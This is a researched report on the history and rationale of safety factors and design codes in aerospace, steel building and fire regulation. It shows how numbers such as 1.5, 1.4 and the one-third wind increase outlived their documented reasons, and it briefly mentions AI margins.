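# Safety factors and design codes: how engineering rules outlive their reasons, and whether AI alignment could have such rules

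## What a safety factor and a design code are

A factor of safety is the ratio of the load at which a part fails to the load its designer expects it to carry. Engineers also use the phrase for the minimum ratio that a rule sets, so "a factor of 2" can describe either a finished part or a requirement. A design code is a published set of such requirements. A committee writes it, and a government often gives it legal force. Most engineers who apply a code had no part in choosing its numbers, and how much of the reasoning behind those numbers reaches them matters in practice in every branch of engineering. It now matters in artificial intelligence too, because AI developers and legislators have begun to write numerical limits and margins.

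### The single factor

A steel rod must hold up 100 kN, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The steel yields, or begins to stretch permanently, at a stress of 250 megapascals (MPa), which is 250 newtons per square millimetre. A rod with a cross-section of 400 mm² would reach that stress at exactly 100 kN. A designer using a safety factor of 2 halves the yield stress to get an allowable stress of 125 MPa, then divides the load by it to find the area needed: 100,000 N ÷ 125 N/mm² = 800 mm². A round rod of that area is about 32 mm across instead of about 23 mm, and it would begin to yield at 200 kN.

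A factor of 2 is ordinary. *Allowable Stresses and Loads*, a teaching page from Missouri S&T, gives 1 to 10 as the range in general use. It also cites a standard machine-design textbook that sets the allowable stress in tension at 0.45 to 0.60 of the yield stress, which corresponds to factors between about 1.7 and 2.2. A safety factor means little, however, unless it's clear what counts as failure. If the steel yields at 250 MPa and breaks at 400 MPa, the same 800 mm² rod has a factor of 2 against yielding and 3.2 against breaking.

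Aerospace engineers attach the factor to the load. The limit load is the largest load they expect in service, and the ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by the factor of safety. Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012), in *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a review for NASA, trace this vocabulary to the U.S. Army Air Corps, which settled it in the 1930s because the terms then in use for design, expected and applied loads were ambiguous. US aviation law still has it: eCFR's *§ 29.301 Loads*, part of the current rules for rotorcraft, defines limit and ultimate loads in the same way. A further term, the margin of safety, compares what the part can carry with what the rule requires:

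margin of safety = (highest load the part can carry without failing ÷ ultimate load) − 1

Suppose that the rod's limit load is 100 kN and, for simplicity, that yielding counts as failure. The ultimate load is then 200 kN, and an 800 mm² rod has a margin of zero. It exactly meets the requirement, and it can carry twice its limit load before it fails, a factor of 2. Many textbooks outside aerospace instead define the margin as the factor minus one. By that definition the same rod has a margin of 1, or 100%, and a part with a margin of zero is about to fail. Raju and colleagues print both definitions, and an engineer who moves between the two fields has to know which one a drawing uses.

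It is harder to say what the extra 400 mm² of steel is for. Raju and colleagues attribute the size of a factor to "engineering judgment and experience" and list what it should account for: variation in materials and workmanship, the limits of the analysis, how serious a failure would be, whether people are aboard, and whether anyone has tested the part. Testing alone can change the factor substantially. For Swift, an astronomy satellite whose requirements they audited, strength-tested hardware needed a factor of 1.4 on ultimate load, while hardware qualified by calculation alone needed 2.0.

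The same review excludes several things from the factor's purpose, including poorly understood ways of failing, serious lapses in the control of material quality, and uncertainty about external loads. The exclusion of load uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a requirement that the reviewers found in their audit. NASA's rules for the Space Shuttle's External Tank, the large fuel tank on which the orbiter rode, demanded a factor of 1.4 in general but only 1.25 for highly predictable loads such as weight and steady thrust. A lower factor for predictable loads seems to make sense only if part of the factor was covering unpredictable ones. The review and the tank rules, both from NASA, thus give different accounts of what a safety factor protects against, and the values 1.4 and 1.25 are compatible with either.

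### Several factors in place of one

A single factor treats every uncertainty alike, although a designer can estimate the weight of a concrete floor far more closely than the weight of the people and furniture that will one day stand on it. In its *Load and Resistance Factor Design Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (1986), the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), the body that writes the main US standard for steel buildings, gave designers a format that separates the two. The design is acceptable when

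φR ≥ Σ γQ

Each Q is a load, and each γ is a load factor, usually above 1, that allows for uncertainty about that load. R is the nominal strength of the part, and φ is a resistance factor, below 1 in the cases here, that allows for uncertainty about the strength. Committees use calculated failure probabilities to help set the factors, though AISC's preface to the 1986 document also gives "past successful usage" as a basis.

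A typical value of φ is 0.90, which AISC's *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (2016) sets for steel yielding in tension. International Code Council's *Demystifying Loads for Building Officials* (2024), a training course on the model building code that US states and cities adopt, gives typical load combinations. Dead load (D) is the structure's own weight and fixed equipment, and live load (L) is what people bring in. The combined load is 1.2D + 1.6L plus a share of any roof, snow or rain load, which is reduced because the loads are unlikely to all peak on the same day. The figure is 1.4D where dead load acts alone.

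AISC prints a single safety factor beside each resistance factor and lets the designer choose between the formats. For steel yielding in tension it is 1.67. The edition now current, from 2022, keeps both formats, and a worked check in design software, Bentley's *V. AISC 360-22 C Tension*, gives strengths of 630 and 419.2 kips for one member under the two methods, a ratio that fits 0.90 and 1.67 exactly. Applied to the rod, the rules give these sections:

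| Rule | Make-up of the 100 kN | Yield strength needed | Section needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | any | 200 kN | 800 mm² |
| AISC single factor, 1.67 | any | 167 kN | 668 mm² |
| Load and resistance factors | 25 kN dead, 75 kN live | (30 + 120) ÷ 0.90 = 167 kN | 667 mm² |
| Load and resistance factors | 75 kN dead, 25 kN live | (90 + 40) ÷ 0.90 = 144 kN | 578 mm² |

The formats give the same result when the live load is three times the dead load, and differ at other ratios. A rod that carries mostly dead load can have a cross-section about an eighth smaller than the single factor allows. The factors also depend on how the rod might fail. Where bolt holes reduce the section, AISC requires a separate check against fracture, with a φ of 0.75 or a single factor of 2.00.

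Splitting the factor makes some of the reasoning visible. The factors of 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load show that the committee trusted estimates of dead load more. But a reader still can't tell why the live-load factor is 1.6 and not 1.5, just as they couldn't tell why the old factor was 2.

### How a rule gets into a code

Many rules begin with a failure or a series of tests. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* noted that the rings joining the solid rocket boosters to the External Tank contained metal weaker than the design required. It asked NASA to reinstate a safety factor of 1.4 for the rings, and that request led to the audit by Raju and colleagues. AISC's rules for plates that hang from a pin through a hole came from laboratory tests, and AISC cites experiments that Johnston published in 1939.

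A committee then turns the experience into a clause. AISC's committee has roughly equal numbers of practising engineers and code officials, academics, and people from firms that make and fabricate steel. The International Code Council's procedure, described in its *The Code Development Process*, is more public. Anyone can propose a change, a committee hears testimony for and against it, and a simple majority decides the committee's recommendation. At least a third of the committee's members must be public safety officials. According to NAHB's *Code Development*, a guide from the US home builders' association, the code is now revised on a three-year cycle in which each proposal goes through two committee hearings and a public comment hearing before government officials cast the final votes online. The council's board can also pass emergency amendments if it sees an immediate threat to health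 and safety. Fine Homebuilding's *How it works code changes* (2012) notes that an objector who loses can appeal only on procedure, so the vote is final on the merits of a number.

Clauses in design codes are usually short. The US rule for large aeroplanes, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), requires a factor of 1.5 on the limit load in a single sentence that includes no reason for the value. A model building code has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it, and according to Fine Homebuilding, lawmakers may adopt all or part of it or change the text. They can therefore enact a number without having seen the evidence for it.

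Codes also borrow from one another. Until 2021 the International Code Council's building code (IBC) printed its own load combinations. Structure magazine's *Part 1* reports that the 2021 edition deleted the main sets and referred designers to ASCE 7, a standard from the American Society of Civil Engineers. The proposal behind the change, posted in *Changes to load combinations in Section 1605 of the 2021 IBC*, gave the sensible reason that the copies had come to differ slightly from the original and engineers were making mistakes with them. The proposal described an alternative set of combinations as "a legacy from the codes that predate the IBC", and that set was still in the code according to the council's 2024 course. The designer of the rod therefore gets 1.6 from one organisation and 0.90 from another, and anyone who wants to know why must consult the records of both.

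Some codes come with a commentary, which explains the provisions but is not binding. AISC's commentary is hundreds of pages long. AISC encourages users to consult it but states that it is not part of the specification.

### What can drop out along the way

This report examines the claim that the numbers in engineering rules tend to outlast the rationale for them. A rationale has three parts, and each can be lost separately. AISC's commentary preserves a good example of each, so we can see what someone who read only the clause would miss.

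**The hazard covered** is the kind of failure the rule is meant to prevent. For eyebars, which are flat steel bars with a round head and a hole for a pin, AISC limits the hole's diameter in high-strength steel to five times the plate's thickness. The clause doesn't name the hazard, but the commentary explains that a thin head under high stress can buckle out of its plane, or "dish". An engineer who believed the limit guarded against tearing might add strength in the wrong place and think the problem was solved.

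**The tested range** is the set of sizes, materials, loads and uses for which there was evidence when the committee wrote the rule. AISC's resistance factor for columns was 0.85 from 1986 until 2005, when the committee raised it to 0.90. The factor had been lower because one strength curve was used for all columns, including a weak group of wide-flange columns welded from a type of rolled plate called universal mill plate. By 2005, fabricators had stopped making columns from that plate, steel had become more uniform, and more test results were available. The change was well founded, but the new factor applies to a narrower range of columns. An old welded column that is still in use falls outside the data that justify 0.90, and an engineer can't tell this from the factor alone.

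A number in a design code can come from measurement, calculation, judgment or a bargain. In 1978 AISC ruled that the slenderness of a column, its effective length divided by a measure of how widely its section spreads, "shall not exceed 200". The commentary attributes 200 to "professional judgment and practical construction economics" and to the difficulty of handling very slender members without damaging them, though the rule's wording suggests a physical limit. Since 2005 the figure has been only a recommendation. An engineer who mistakes a convention for a physical limit wastes steel, while the reverse mistake can cause a collapse.

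These examples count against the strongest version of the claim, because AISC published its reasons. But they appear in a text that is not binding, and a legislature can adopt the clause without it. The International Code Council also requires its committees to document a reason for each vote, but a reason for voting yes may not explain how the number was derived. AISC also warns that its specification is for "routine use", not for rarely encountered problems, and that applying it takes professional judgment. This leaves individual engineers to handle the unusual cases, where the rationale matters most.

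Several kinds of evidence bear on how often rules lose their reasons and whether the loss does harm. Archival studies can establish where a number came from, and occasionally that nobody recorded a reason for it, but a poorly justified number may still be a good one. Probability theory can show how far a safety factor lowers the chance of failure, provided that the assumed spread of loads and strengths is right. Laboratory tests can show a rule failing outside its tested range, though only for the specimens someone chose to break. Inquiries into collapses reconstruct in detail how a rule went wrong, but because they start from disasters, they don't count the times the same misuse did no damage. Surveys of many failures give proportions that depend on how the surveyors classified the causes. When researchers give a group of engineers the same problem, the scatter in the answers indicates how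 well judgment substitutes for a missing reason, and trials of remedies can show whether engineers design better when they are given the reasons. For AI, the evidence is mostly company frameworks, statutes and incident reports, which are enough to establish whether a margin has a stated reason but seldom whether the margin would hold.

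## Origins of the numbers used in aircraft, spacecraft and steel buildings

In September 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his flying machine to sustain about five times his own weight. Engineers now call such a multiple a load factor. To work out a safety factor, they also need the largest load the pilot is likely to impose in flight. For the next thirty years American designers had no agreed value for that load. Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, a history for the US Air Force, explain how designers arrived at one. They rely mainly on Epstein, who prepared the Army Air Corps's structural specification of 1936, and Shanley, who worked for the civil aviation authority in the same decade.

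### From 2.0 to 1.5 in aircraft

Designers in the 1920s knew the load factor that an aeroplane had to withstand without breaking, about 6 for a typical civil machine. They generally assumed that the largest load in service would be half of that, although no regulation required pilots to stay within this limit. The assumption appeared in textbooks of the time as a "factor of safety" of 2.0.

In a 1924 flight test, James Doolittle pulled an Army fighter up so sharply that it reached a load factor of 7.8, close to its design value of 8.5. The Air Corps then raised the design value for fighters to 12. Ebner's historical review for NATO's aeronautical advisory group, *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (1957), notes that dividing 12 by the measured peaks of about 8 gives a safety factor of roughly 1.5. By 1930 pilots had reached a load factor of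 9 in one of the newer fighters, which reduced the safety factor to 1.33.

The 1930 tests also produced two reports that drew opposite conclusions from the same data. Instruments on the fighter's tail had recorded loads about two-thirds as large as the design loads. One group of engineers assumed that the proper factor was 2.0 and concluded that the design loads were too low, while another assumed 1.5 and concluded that the measurements supported it. Muller and Schmid comment that neither value had any statistical backing.

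The Air Corps first required a safety factor of 1.5 in 1930, for tails only. Designers had to calculate the load on the tail in steady flight and add 50 per cent, which the Air Corps called a factor of safety "for material". In March 1934 a revision of its design handbook extended the factor to the whole aeroplane, and the civil authority adopted the same minimum that year. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a NASA paper by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces the number from there to 14 CFR 25.303, today's one-sentence rule for large aeroplanes.

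The two witnesses remembered different reasons for choosing 1.5. Epstein recalled that aeroplanes were already flying at two-thirds or more of their ultimate load, "and nothing was happening to the structure", so a lower factor seemed natural. Shanley wanted to keep the permitted loads high. A fighter built to break at a load factor of 12 could legally fly to 6 under a factor of 2.0, and to 8 under a factor of 1.5. Pilots were already flying to 8, so the lower factor did not penalise existing aeroplanes. By both accounts, 1.5 described how Americans built and flew aeroplanes around 1930. The aeroplanes' survival was some evidence that the factor was adequate, but nobody had worked out how much strength they needed.

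Other organisations chose different factors for similar aircraft. The US Navy wanted horizontal tails to take 1.5 times the balancing load without permanent bending and 2.0 times without breaking. An Air Corps study recommended a single factor for everything and proposed 1.5 because the tail rule had set a precedent. Britain used 2.0 until 1936 and later reduced it to 1.5, while Germany settled on 1.8 in 1936. For very heavy aeroplanes, the American rules required a slightly stronger wing than the German rules despite their lower safety factor. Ebner calculates that the German rules multiplied an expected load factor of 2.0 by 1.8 to get 3.6, while the American rules multiplied 2.5 by 1.5 to get 3.75.

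### The aluminium story

Engineers often explain 1.5 as the ratio of aluminium's ultimate strength to its yield strength. The explanation is attractive because a part made of such a metal would begin to yield just above the limit load and break just above the ultimate load, with nothing wasted. Zipay and colleagues test it against a handbook of 1940, from which these values come:

| Material | Ultimate strength (psi) | Yield strength (psi) | Ratio |
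|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce, bending | 9,400 | 6,200 | 1.52 |
| Spruce, compression | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1.25 |
| 1025 steel | 55,000 | 36,000 | 1.53 |
| X-4130 steel, thinner plate and tube | 95,000 | 75,000 | 1.27 |
| 17ST aluminium sheet | 55,000 | 32,000 | 1.72 |
| 24ST aluminium sheet | 62,000 | 40,000 | 1.55 |
| 24SRT aluminium sheet | 65,000 | 50,000 | 1.30 |

The Air Corps adopted a factor of 1.5 for tails before it began to use 24ST, the alloy in the story. The ratio for 24ST is close to 1.5, but the aluminium in service at the time was 17ST, which would have given a factor of 1.7. Epstein also said that material properties had played no part in the Air Corps's decision.

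The table is weaker evidence than Zipay and colleagues suggest. They write that the other airframe materials of the time did not have a ratio of 1.5, yet they list 1025 steel, which was widely used through the 1920s, at 1.53 and spruce in bending at 1.52. Materials may also have influenced the choice indirectly. If a metal yields at two-thirds of its breaking strength and aeroplanes return without permanent bends, engineers might infer that nobody has flown them beyond two-thirds of their design load. Shanley distrusted this inference because compression members fail by buckling and tension members usually fail at their joints. The order of events and Epstein's testimony, rather than the table, disprove the aluminium story.

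In 1939, five years after the handbook revision, the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps's engineering centre, seriously considered lowering the factor. He believed that it was the ratio of a metal's breaking strength to its yield strength, and this ratio was smaller in newer alloys. He dropped the idea after a colleague explained that the factor allowed for the many uncertainties in aeroplane design. His own organisation had written the rule, but its text did not explain the basis for the factor.

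### What the factor covers

Zipay and colleagues name three things that the 1.5 factor is there to cover:

- loads in service that inadvertently exceed the limit load
- bending or twisting beyond the limit load that could endanger the structure
- parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the stress analysis assumed

They exclude errors in the analysis, poor design, variation in material strength, and manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes or missing parts. They call it "merely a serendipitous occurrence" if the factor saves an aeroplane with a missing part.

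The older sources don't support such a neat division. In 1930 the Air Corps described the factor as "for material". Engineers who defended 1.5 soon afterwards said that the extra 50 per cent allowed for imperfect materials, approximate analysis and ignorance of the loads. The explanation that settled the matter in 1939 included inaccurate stress analysis, fatigue and the suggestion that the factor gave some protection against shellfire. The white paper by Raju and colleagues excludes uncertainty about external loads from what the factor covers, whereas Zipay and colleagues put it first. In a NASA briefing, *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, Modlin and Zipay (2014) state that the white paper got some of the factor's history wrong.

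These lists can't all be historically accurate, but they matter as instructions to engineers. Spare strength can be used against any hazard, so whatever a badly drilled hole uses up is unavailable when the aeroplane meets a gust. Zipay and colleagues exclude bad analysis and bad parts, which implies that engineers should control those through competent checking and inspection and leave the whole margin for unforeseen loads. They also report that many aerospace degree courses don't teach the factor's origin, and that engineers learn to use it on the job.

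Loads above the limit do occur. Zipay and colleagues list seven airliners that broke up in flight between 1963 and 1991, six of them in storms or severe turbulence, and three others that survived. In 1979 a Boeing 727 lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and landed with substantial damage but no deaths. In 1985 a Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the people aboard felt as much as 5g. If the 747 was built to the American limit of 2.5g, the 1.5 factor required it to withstand only 3.75g, so its survival must have depended partly on strength beyond the requirement or on a weight below the design weight. These cases show why aircraft need a margin, but not how many would have been lost with a factor of 1.4.

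### The 1.4 factor for spacecraft

In the 1950s, engineers designing missiles and boosters reopened the question of the safety factor, because they had strong reasons to save weight and often had no crew to protect. A committee of the US armed services began to draft common rules for guided missiles in 1953. The Navy wanted a factor of 1.5 where a failure could endanger people or the launching aircraft, while the Air Force had already settled informally on 1.25. The committee responded by deleting the number from its draft and letting each service insert its own. The Air Force and Navy published 1.25 in 1959. Muller and Schmid could not fully document how that number was derived, and they describe a process of philosophical trial and error.

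The 1.4 factor came from an Air Force laboratory study for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a crewed spaceplane to be launched on a large booster. The study examined whether the booster needed the full 1.5. Its engineers wanted to load the metal closer to its yield strength, but they were unsure how large pressure vessels would behave under flight loads and heat. They therefore chose a pair of factors, 1.4 against breaking and 1.1 against yielding. The study considered the ratio of ultimate to yield strength in booster materials, so reasoning like that in the aluminium story did eventually help to set a safety factor, though not the aircraft one.

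The second factor, 1.1, makes the earlier steel rod (limit load 100 kN, yield at 250 MPa, breaking at 400 MPa) thicker. The rod needs a cross-section of 110,000 ÷ 250 = 440 mm² to avoid yielding at 110 kN and 140,000 ÷ 400 = 350 mm² to avoid breaking at 140 kN, so it must be 440 mm². Without the 1.1 it could be 400 mm², but it would then start to stretch permanently as soon as the load passed the limit. If the steel yielded at 340 MPa instead, the 1.1 would make no difference, because the rod would need 350 mm² to avoid breaking with or without it. The factor affects the size when the ratio of ultimate to yield strength is above 1.4 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.27.

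Muller and Schmid wrote in 1978 that the laboratory intended the factor of 1.4 only for the X-20 booster, and only together with a yield factor of 1.1. The use of 1.4 nevertheless set a precedent. Muller and Schmid reported that both factors had appeared in Air Force and NASA requirements for crewed spacecraft. Zipay and colleagues later reported that NASA's programmes accept 1.4 with a yield factor of 1.0. Neither history identifies a decision to drop the 1.1.

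NASA introduced its current standard in 1996, after managers complained that practice varied between its centres. A working group of engineers from all the centres set the minimum factors by consensus. According to Modlin and Zipay, the standard pairs the factor of 1.4 with a yield factor of 1.0 where engineers test a separate specimen, and 1.25 where they test the vehicle that will fly, so the yield factor now adds a margin only in the second case.

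NASA's engineers compensated for the lower ultimate factor by updating the flight software on launch day to control loads, restricting how vehicles re-entered, and checking their models against measurements in flight. In the working group, engineers from the robotic and crewed programmes agreed that going below 1.4 would save too little weight to justify the added risk. In a formula fitted to aluminium aeroplanes from 1930 to 1950, structural weight is proportional to the factor raised to the power 0.604, so a cut from 1.5 to 1.4 saves only about 4 per cent.

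### How 2.0 became permission not to test

Early in NASA's shuttle programme, some Air Force payloads that had already passed tests to ultimate load needed modifications before they could fly. Testing them again made little sense, so engineers agreed to accept the modifications without a test if calculations showed a safety factor of 2.0. The International Space Station's rules later allowed 2.0 for untested structures whose design loads arose mainly in orbit.

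Both permissions had conditions. Zipay and colleagues write that as the number spread among designers of shuttle and station payloads, it often became a general rule for untested structures. They had recently met engineers who used a factor of 2.0 to justify not testing a spacecraft's main structure, which they call unacceptable. If the designer has misunderstood which parts carry the load, a bigger factor doesn't help, because the calculation applies it to the wrong forces, but testing can reveal the error. The rules for Constellation, NASA's later programme for crewed exploration, accordingly stated that no factor of safety removes the need for tests, and they called for case-by-case decisions.

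NASA's practice varied, so the history is not simply one of a sound rule that was later misused. NASA accepted 2.0 for untested metal components on the Hubble Space Telescope, as it did for untested hardware on Swift. But Skylab, the 1970s space station, used 3.0 for its untested launch shroud, and NASA's Goddard centre recommends 2.6 for untested structures. An engineer looking for a precedent could find several values, of which 2.0 added the least weight. Zipay and colleagues present their account of how 2.0 spread as an attempt at reconstruction, and they don't cite a failure that resulted from its use.

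### The one-third increase for wind

For most of the twentieth century, American designers of steel buildings could raise the allowable stress by a third when the load included wind. For a rod with a safety factor of 2 against yielding, this would raise the allowable stress from 125 to 167 MPa and lower the factor to 1.5. By the 1970s the provision also covered earthquakes and had many critics. Every year some building official proposed removing it from the Uniform Building Code, one of the model codes of the time, but the proposal always failed.

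In 1977 Ellifritt, in *The Mysterious 1/3 Stress Increase*, described his attempt to find out what the increase was for. He asked many prominent steel designers whether they used it and why. A great many answered that AISC permitted it and that they didn't know the reason. He gives no count, and he calls the project informal, so the result can't support a percentage. The others offered three explanations, which he then looked for in print:

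| Proposed reason | What would follow from it | Support Ellifritt found |
|---|---|---|
| Strong wind is brief, local and rare | A lower safety factor against wind is acceptable | Most of the works that gave a reason |
| Steel yields at a higher stress when the load arrives quickly | The true safety factor doesn't fall | None |
| The highest wind and the highest live load will rarely coincide | The increase should not apply to wind and dead load alone | Two works |

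The practice was older than any of the explanations for it. Cooper's railway bridge specifications of 1896 allowed 25% more stress for wind and gave no reason. Ketchum's rules for mill buildings did the same in 1903, and New York City's code of 1904 allowed 50% more, also without explanation. AISC included a one-third increase in its first specification in 1923 and left it virtually unchanged for 51 years, apart from extending it to earthquakes. The earliest explanation Ellifritt could find was in a 1930 textbook by Robins Fleming, who wrote that wind loads "are intermittent and seldom reach their maximum".

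Fleming also recorded that New York then allowed 16,000 psi in ordinary tension and 50 per cent more with wind, while Chicago allowed 18,000 psi and a third more. With wind, both limits come to 24,000 psi. It looks as if engineers had a total stress they were comfortable with and each city chose the fraction that produced it, although Ellifritt doesn't draw that conclusion and the coincidence can't prove it.

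The missing reason became a practical problem when the national load standard began letting designers multiply certain combined loads by 0.75, on the grounds that the loads were unlikely to peak together. Multiplying the load by three-quarters has the same effect on a member's size as multiplying the allowable stress by four-thirds. A designer who did both to the whole load would need only 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 of the original steel, and the rod's factor of 2 would fall to about 1.1. If the one-third increase already accounted for the low chance of loads peaking together, that designer would have counted the same effect twice. If it accounted for the short duration of wind loads, the two allowances would be separate and using both might be defensible. The text of the rule didn't settle which was right. In 1974 AISC barred designers from combining them, but Ellifritt continued to argue that the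 two had different purposes.

Ellifritt was also inclined to keep the increase. He acknowledged that newer wind standards accounted directly for rare winds and short gusts, which removed much of Fleming's reason for it. But those standards had raised some wind pressures by 30 per cent or more, and abolishing the increase too would raise the effective load by about 70 per cent (1.3 × 4/3). He expected the total load on a building to be about what designers had always used. This argument defends the provision by its results and doesn't depend on why it was adopted. Ellifritt worked for the trade association of metal building manufacturers, whose members stood to gain from lighter wind requirements, but anyone can check his arithmetic.

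The withdrawal took decades and depended on the same question. Mueller and Carter, in an article for Modern Steel Construction (2003), trace it through successive editions of ASCE 7, the load standard. The commentary to the 1995 edition called allowances for the duration of a load "independent concepts" that designers could combine with the 0.75 reduction. The 1998 commentary called it unsafe to use the one-third increase and the 0.75 reduction together, and AISC then amended its specification to match. The International Building Code of 2000 still allowed the increase with its alternative load combinations, the legacy set mentioned in the previous section, because the code did not cite AISC's amendment until its 2003 edition.

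A year later Carter, the chief structural engineer at AISC, found it odd that the commentary to the 2002 load standard treated the 0.75 reduction as essentially the same as the old one-third increase and attributed it mainly to the low chance of loads occurring together. Ellifritt had found only two works in favour of that explanation. The standard's writers had given the provision a clear purpose, though probably not the one most earlier engineers had in mind.

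### Limits of the archival evidence

The histories of the 1.5 factor rely largely on the same few sources. Muller and Schmid drew almost everything they wrote about it from Epstein, Shanley and one regional office's history, and knew of no other specific sources. Zipay and colleagues relied on Muller and Schmid. If Epstein misremembered why the Air Corps chose 1.5, the later accounts repeat his mistake. Ellifritt searched published specifications and textbooks, so he may have missed reasons that a committee discussed but never printed.

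We also can't tell from these cases how often the reasons for rules are lost. Ellifritt began with a rule that engineers were already arguing about, and Zipay and colleagues wrote because they kept encountering misconceptions. People rarely research the history of rules that everyone understands. A fair estimate would require picking clauses from a code at random and searching for the origin of each.

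The archival evidence is weakest on harm, since none of these sources traces a crash or a collapse to a forgotten reason. The airliners on NASA's list broke up in extreme weather or, in one case, after a thrust reverser deployed in flight. Neither Ellifritt nor Mueller and Carter cite a building that failed because of the one-third increase.

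## Origins of the numbers in fire safety rules

Ellifritt found three competing explanations for the purpose of the one-third stress increase. The purposes of the main numbers in British fire regulation are better documented, because committees wrote some of them down. Fire resistance is the time for which a wall, floor or column keeps doing its job in a test furnace. Approved Document B, England's official fire guidance, as amended in 2020, recommends 30 minutes of fire resistance for flats up to 5 m high, 60 minutes up to 18 m, 90 up to 30 m and 120 above that. *The Rise and Rise of Fire Resistance* (Law and Bisby, 2020) traces how these periods entered British rules and shows that 30 and 60 minutes began as answers to different questions.

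### Sachs's classes and Woolson's curve

After a warehouse fire in London in 1897, the architect Edwin Sachs set up the British Fire Prevention Committee, which tested building products in gas furnaces. Traders were selling all sorts of materials as "fireproof". At a congress in 1903, Sachs proposed the term "fire-resisting" instead, with three classes based on how long a construction survived in the furnace. Ira Woolson, an American delegate, later led a committee of the US National Fire Protection Association that replaced the class names with ratings in hours.

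| Sachs's class | Minimum time in the furnace | Apparent purpose | Woolson's class, 1917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 45 or 60 minutes | Help people escape and firefighters work | 1 hour |
| Partial | 90 or 120 minutes | The same, for longer | 2 hours |
| Full | 150 or 240 minutes | Survive until all the contents have burned | 4 hours |

*The Historical Narrative of the Standard Temperature–Time Heating Curve for Structures* (Gales, Chorlton and Jeanneret, 2020) lists the paired times as sub-classes, and Woolson's hours equal the higher time in each pair. The purposes are an inference, since Sachs asked only for the "fullest protection obtainable in practical circumstances" in his top class and didn't say which buildings needed which class. Law and Bisby rely partly on the discussion after Sachs's paper, in which a War Office delegate saw value in temporary protection "if you can hold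 a fire for three-quarters of an hour".

Two laboratories can compare results only if their furnaces heat the specimens in the same way. Woolson's committee therefore proposed a standard curve of temperature against time. FSETools' *ISO 834 Standard Fire* gives the formula for its modern international descendant, where T is the furnace temperature in degrees Celsius and t is the time in minutes:

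T = 345 log₁₀(8t + 1) + 20

The furnace should reach 842 °C after 30 minutes, 945 °C after 60 and 1,049 °C after 120. A real fire runs out of fuel and cools, but the prescribed temperature keeps rising until the test ends.

In 1915 Woolson told colleagues that his committee was feeling its way "in an entirely unknown field". Two years later he urged them to get the curve as nearly right as possible before adopting it, because it would be "pretty hard to change" afterwards. The American version of the curve has stayed essentially the same for more than a century.

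Nobody has found a document that explains the curve's temperatures. Some engineers believe they came from the melting points of metals and cite a 1963 paper, but Gales and colleagues found no such statement in it. Woolson said in 1918 that he had presented the curve "purely as an arbitrary curve". Gales and colleagues suggest that it combined two older New York test rules, one from 1896 that required about 2,000 °F (1,093 °C) and one from 1902 that required an average of 1,700 °F (927 °C). Products that had passed the older tests could then have kept their approval. Law and Bisby instead derive the curve from Sachs's work and show that the temperatures in one of his tests in August 1903 followed it closely. This match doesn't settle the curve's origin, because the New York data also fit and the instruments used in New York could be wrong by 300 °C.

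### Ingberg's conversion of fuel into minutes

The curve made it possible to rank products, but not to determine how many hours of fire resistance a particular building needed. Simon Ingberg of the US National Bureau of Standards tried to work this out by burning real contents in real rooms. For a 1928 test, according to Fire Engineering's *Unlike Wine, Fire Tests Don’t Get Better with Age*, he loaded two adjoining buildings in Washington with 7½ to 30 pounds of waste lumber per square foot.

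Ingberg plotted the temperature of each fire against time and measured the area under the curve. He found how long the standard furnace would take to build up the same area, and treated a furnace test of that length as equivalent to the real fire. He also proposed that a fire's severity was proportional to the weight of combustible contents per unit of floor area. A survey of furniture and paper could therefore give the minutes of fire resistance a structure needed to survive until burnout, when all the fuel has gone.

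Ingberg knew that the equal-area method was approximate, and later fire scientists found no theoretical justification for it. Half an hour at 1,000 °C and an hour at 500 °C give the same area under the temperature-time curve, measured from 0 °C, but structural steel keeps most of its strength at 500 °C and almost none at 1,000 °C.

In 1946 Britain's Fire Grading Committee combined Ingberg's results with British research and sorted buildings by how much combustible material they contained. It concluded that offices and flats, which were in the lowest group, needed one hour of fire resistance to survive burnout. It warned that this was an average and that some fires would be worse. For buildings that did not have to survive burnout, it used 30 minutes, which might still give firefighters time to act.

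Neither the half-hour nor the one-hour figure was new. Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 248.00* (2014) reproduces an early American test standard that already lists a half-hour class, and London's by-laws of 1938 had required 30 minutes for low flats and offices. The meaning of the one-hour figure had changed. In Woolson's scheme it replaced temporary protection, which was not meant to survive burnout, but by 1946 it was the British figure for surviving burnout in a flat.

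### Two purposes in the same unit

The model by-laws of 1952 turned the committee's work into requirements that local authorities could adopt. Residential buildings of up to two storeys needed no fire resistance, those up to 50 feet needed 30 minutes, and taller ones needed an hour. Buildings with a 30-minute requirement were supposed to stand long enough for people to leave and, with luck, for firefighters to intervene. Those with a 60-minute requirement were supposed to still be standing after an average fire had burned itself out. Someone who reads only the by-laws would naturally miss this difference in purpose and assume that 60 minutes meant twice as much of the same protection.

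The difference matters to anyone who adjusts the numbers. Raising a small block of flats from 30 minutes to 45 gives its occupants more time, but by the committee's reasoning the block still isn't expected to survive burnout. Neither is a 60-minute warehouse with far more to burn. To tell which purpose a structure can serve, a reader needs to know what is inside it as well as its rating in minutes.

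A fire rating in minutes does not predict how long a building will last in a real fire. New Steel Construction's *What is fire resistance* suggests that the confusion may have begun with Sachs, whose definitions drew on both furnace tests and experience of actual fires. Furnace tests can also differ in severity. SteelConstruction.info's *Fire testing* explains that a plate-shaped temperature sensor warms up more slowly than a small bead, so a furnace controlled by plates needs more heat to follow the same temperature curve. Europe has adopted plate sensors but the United States has not, so an hour-long test is harsher in a European furnace, other things being equal.

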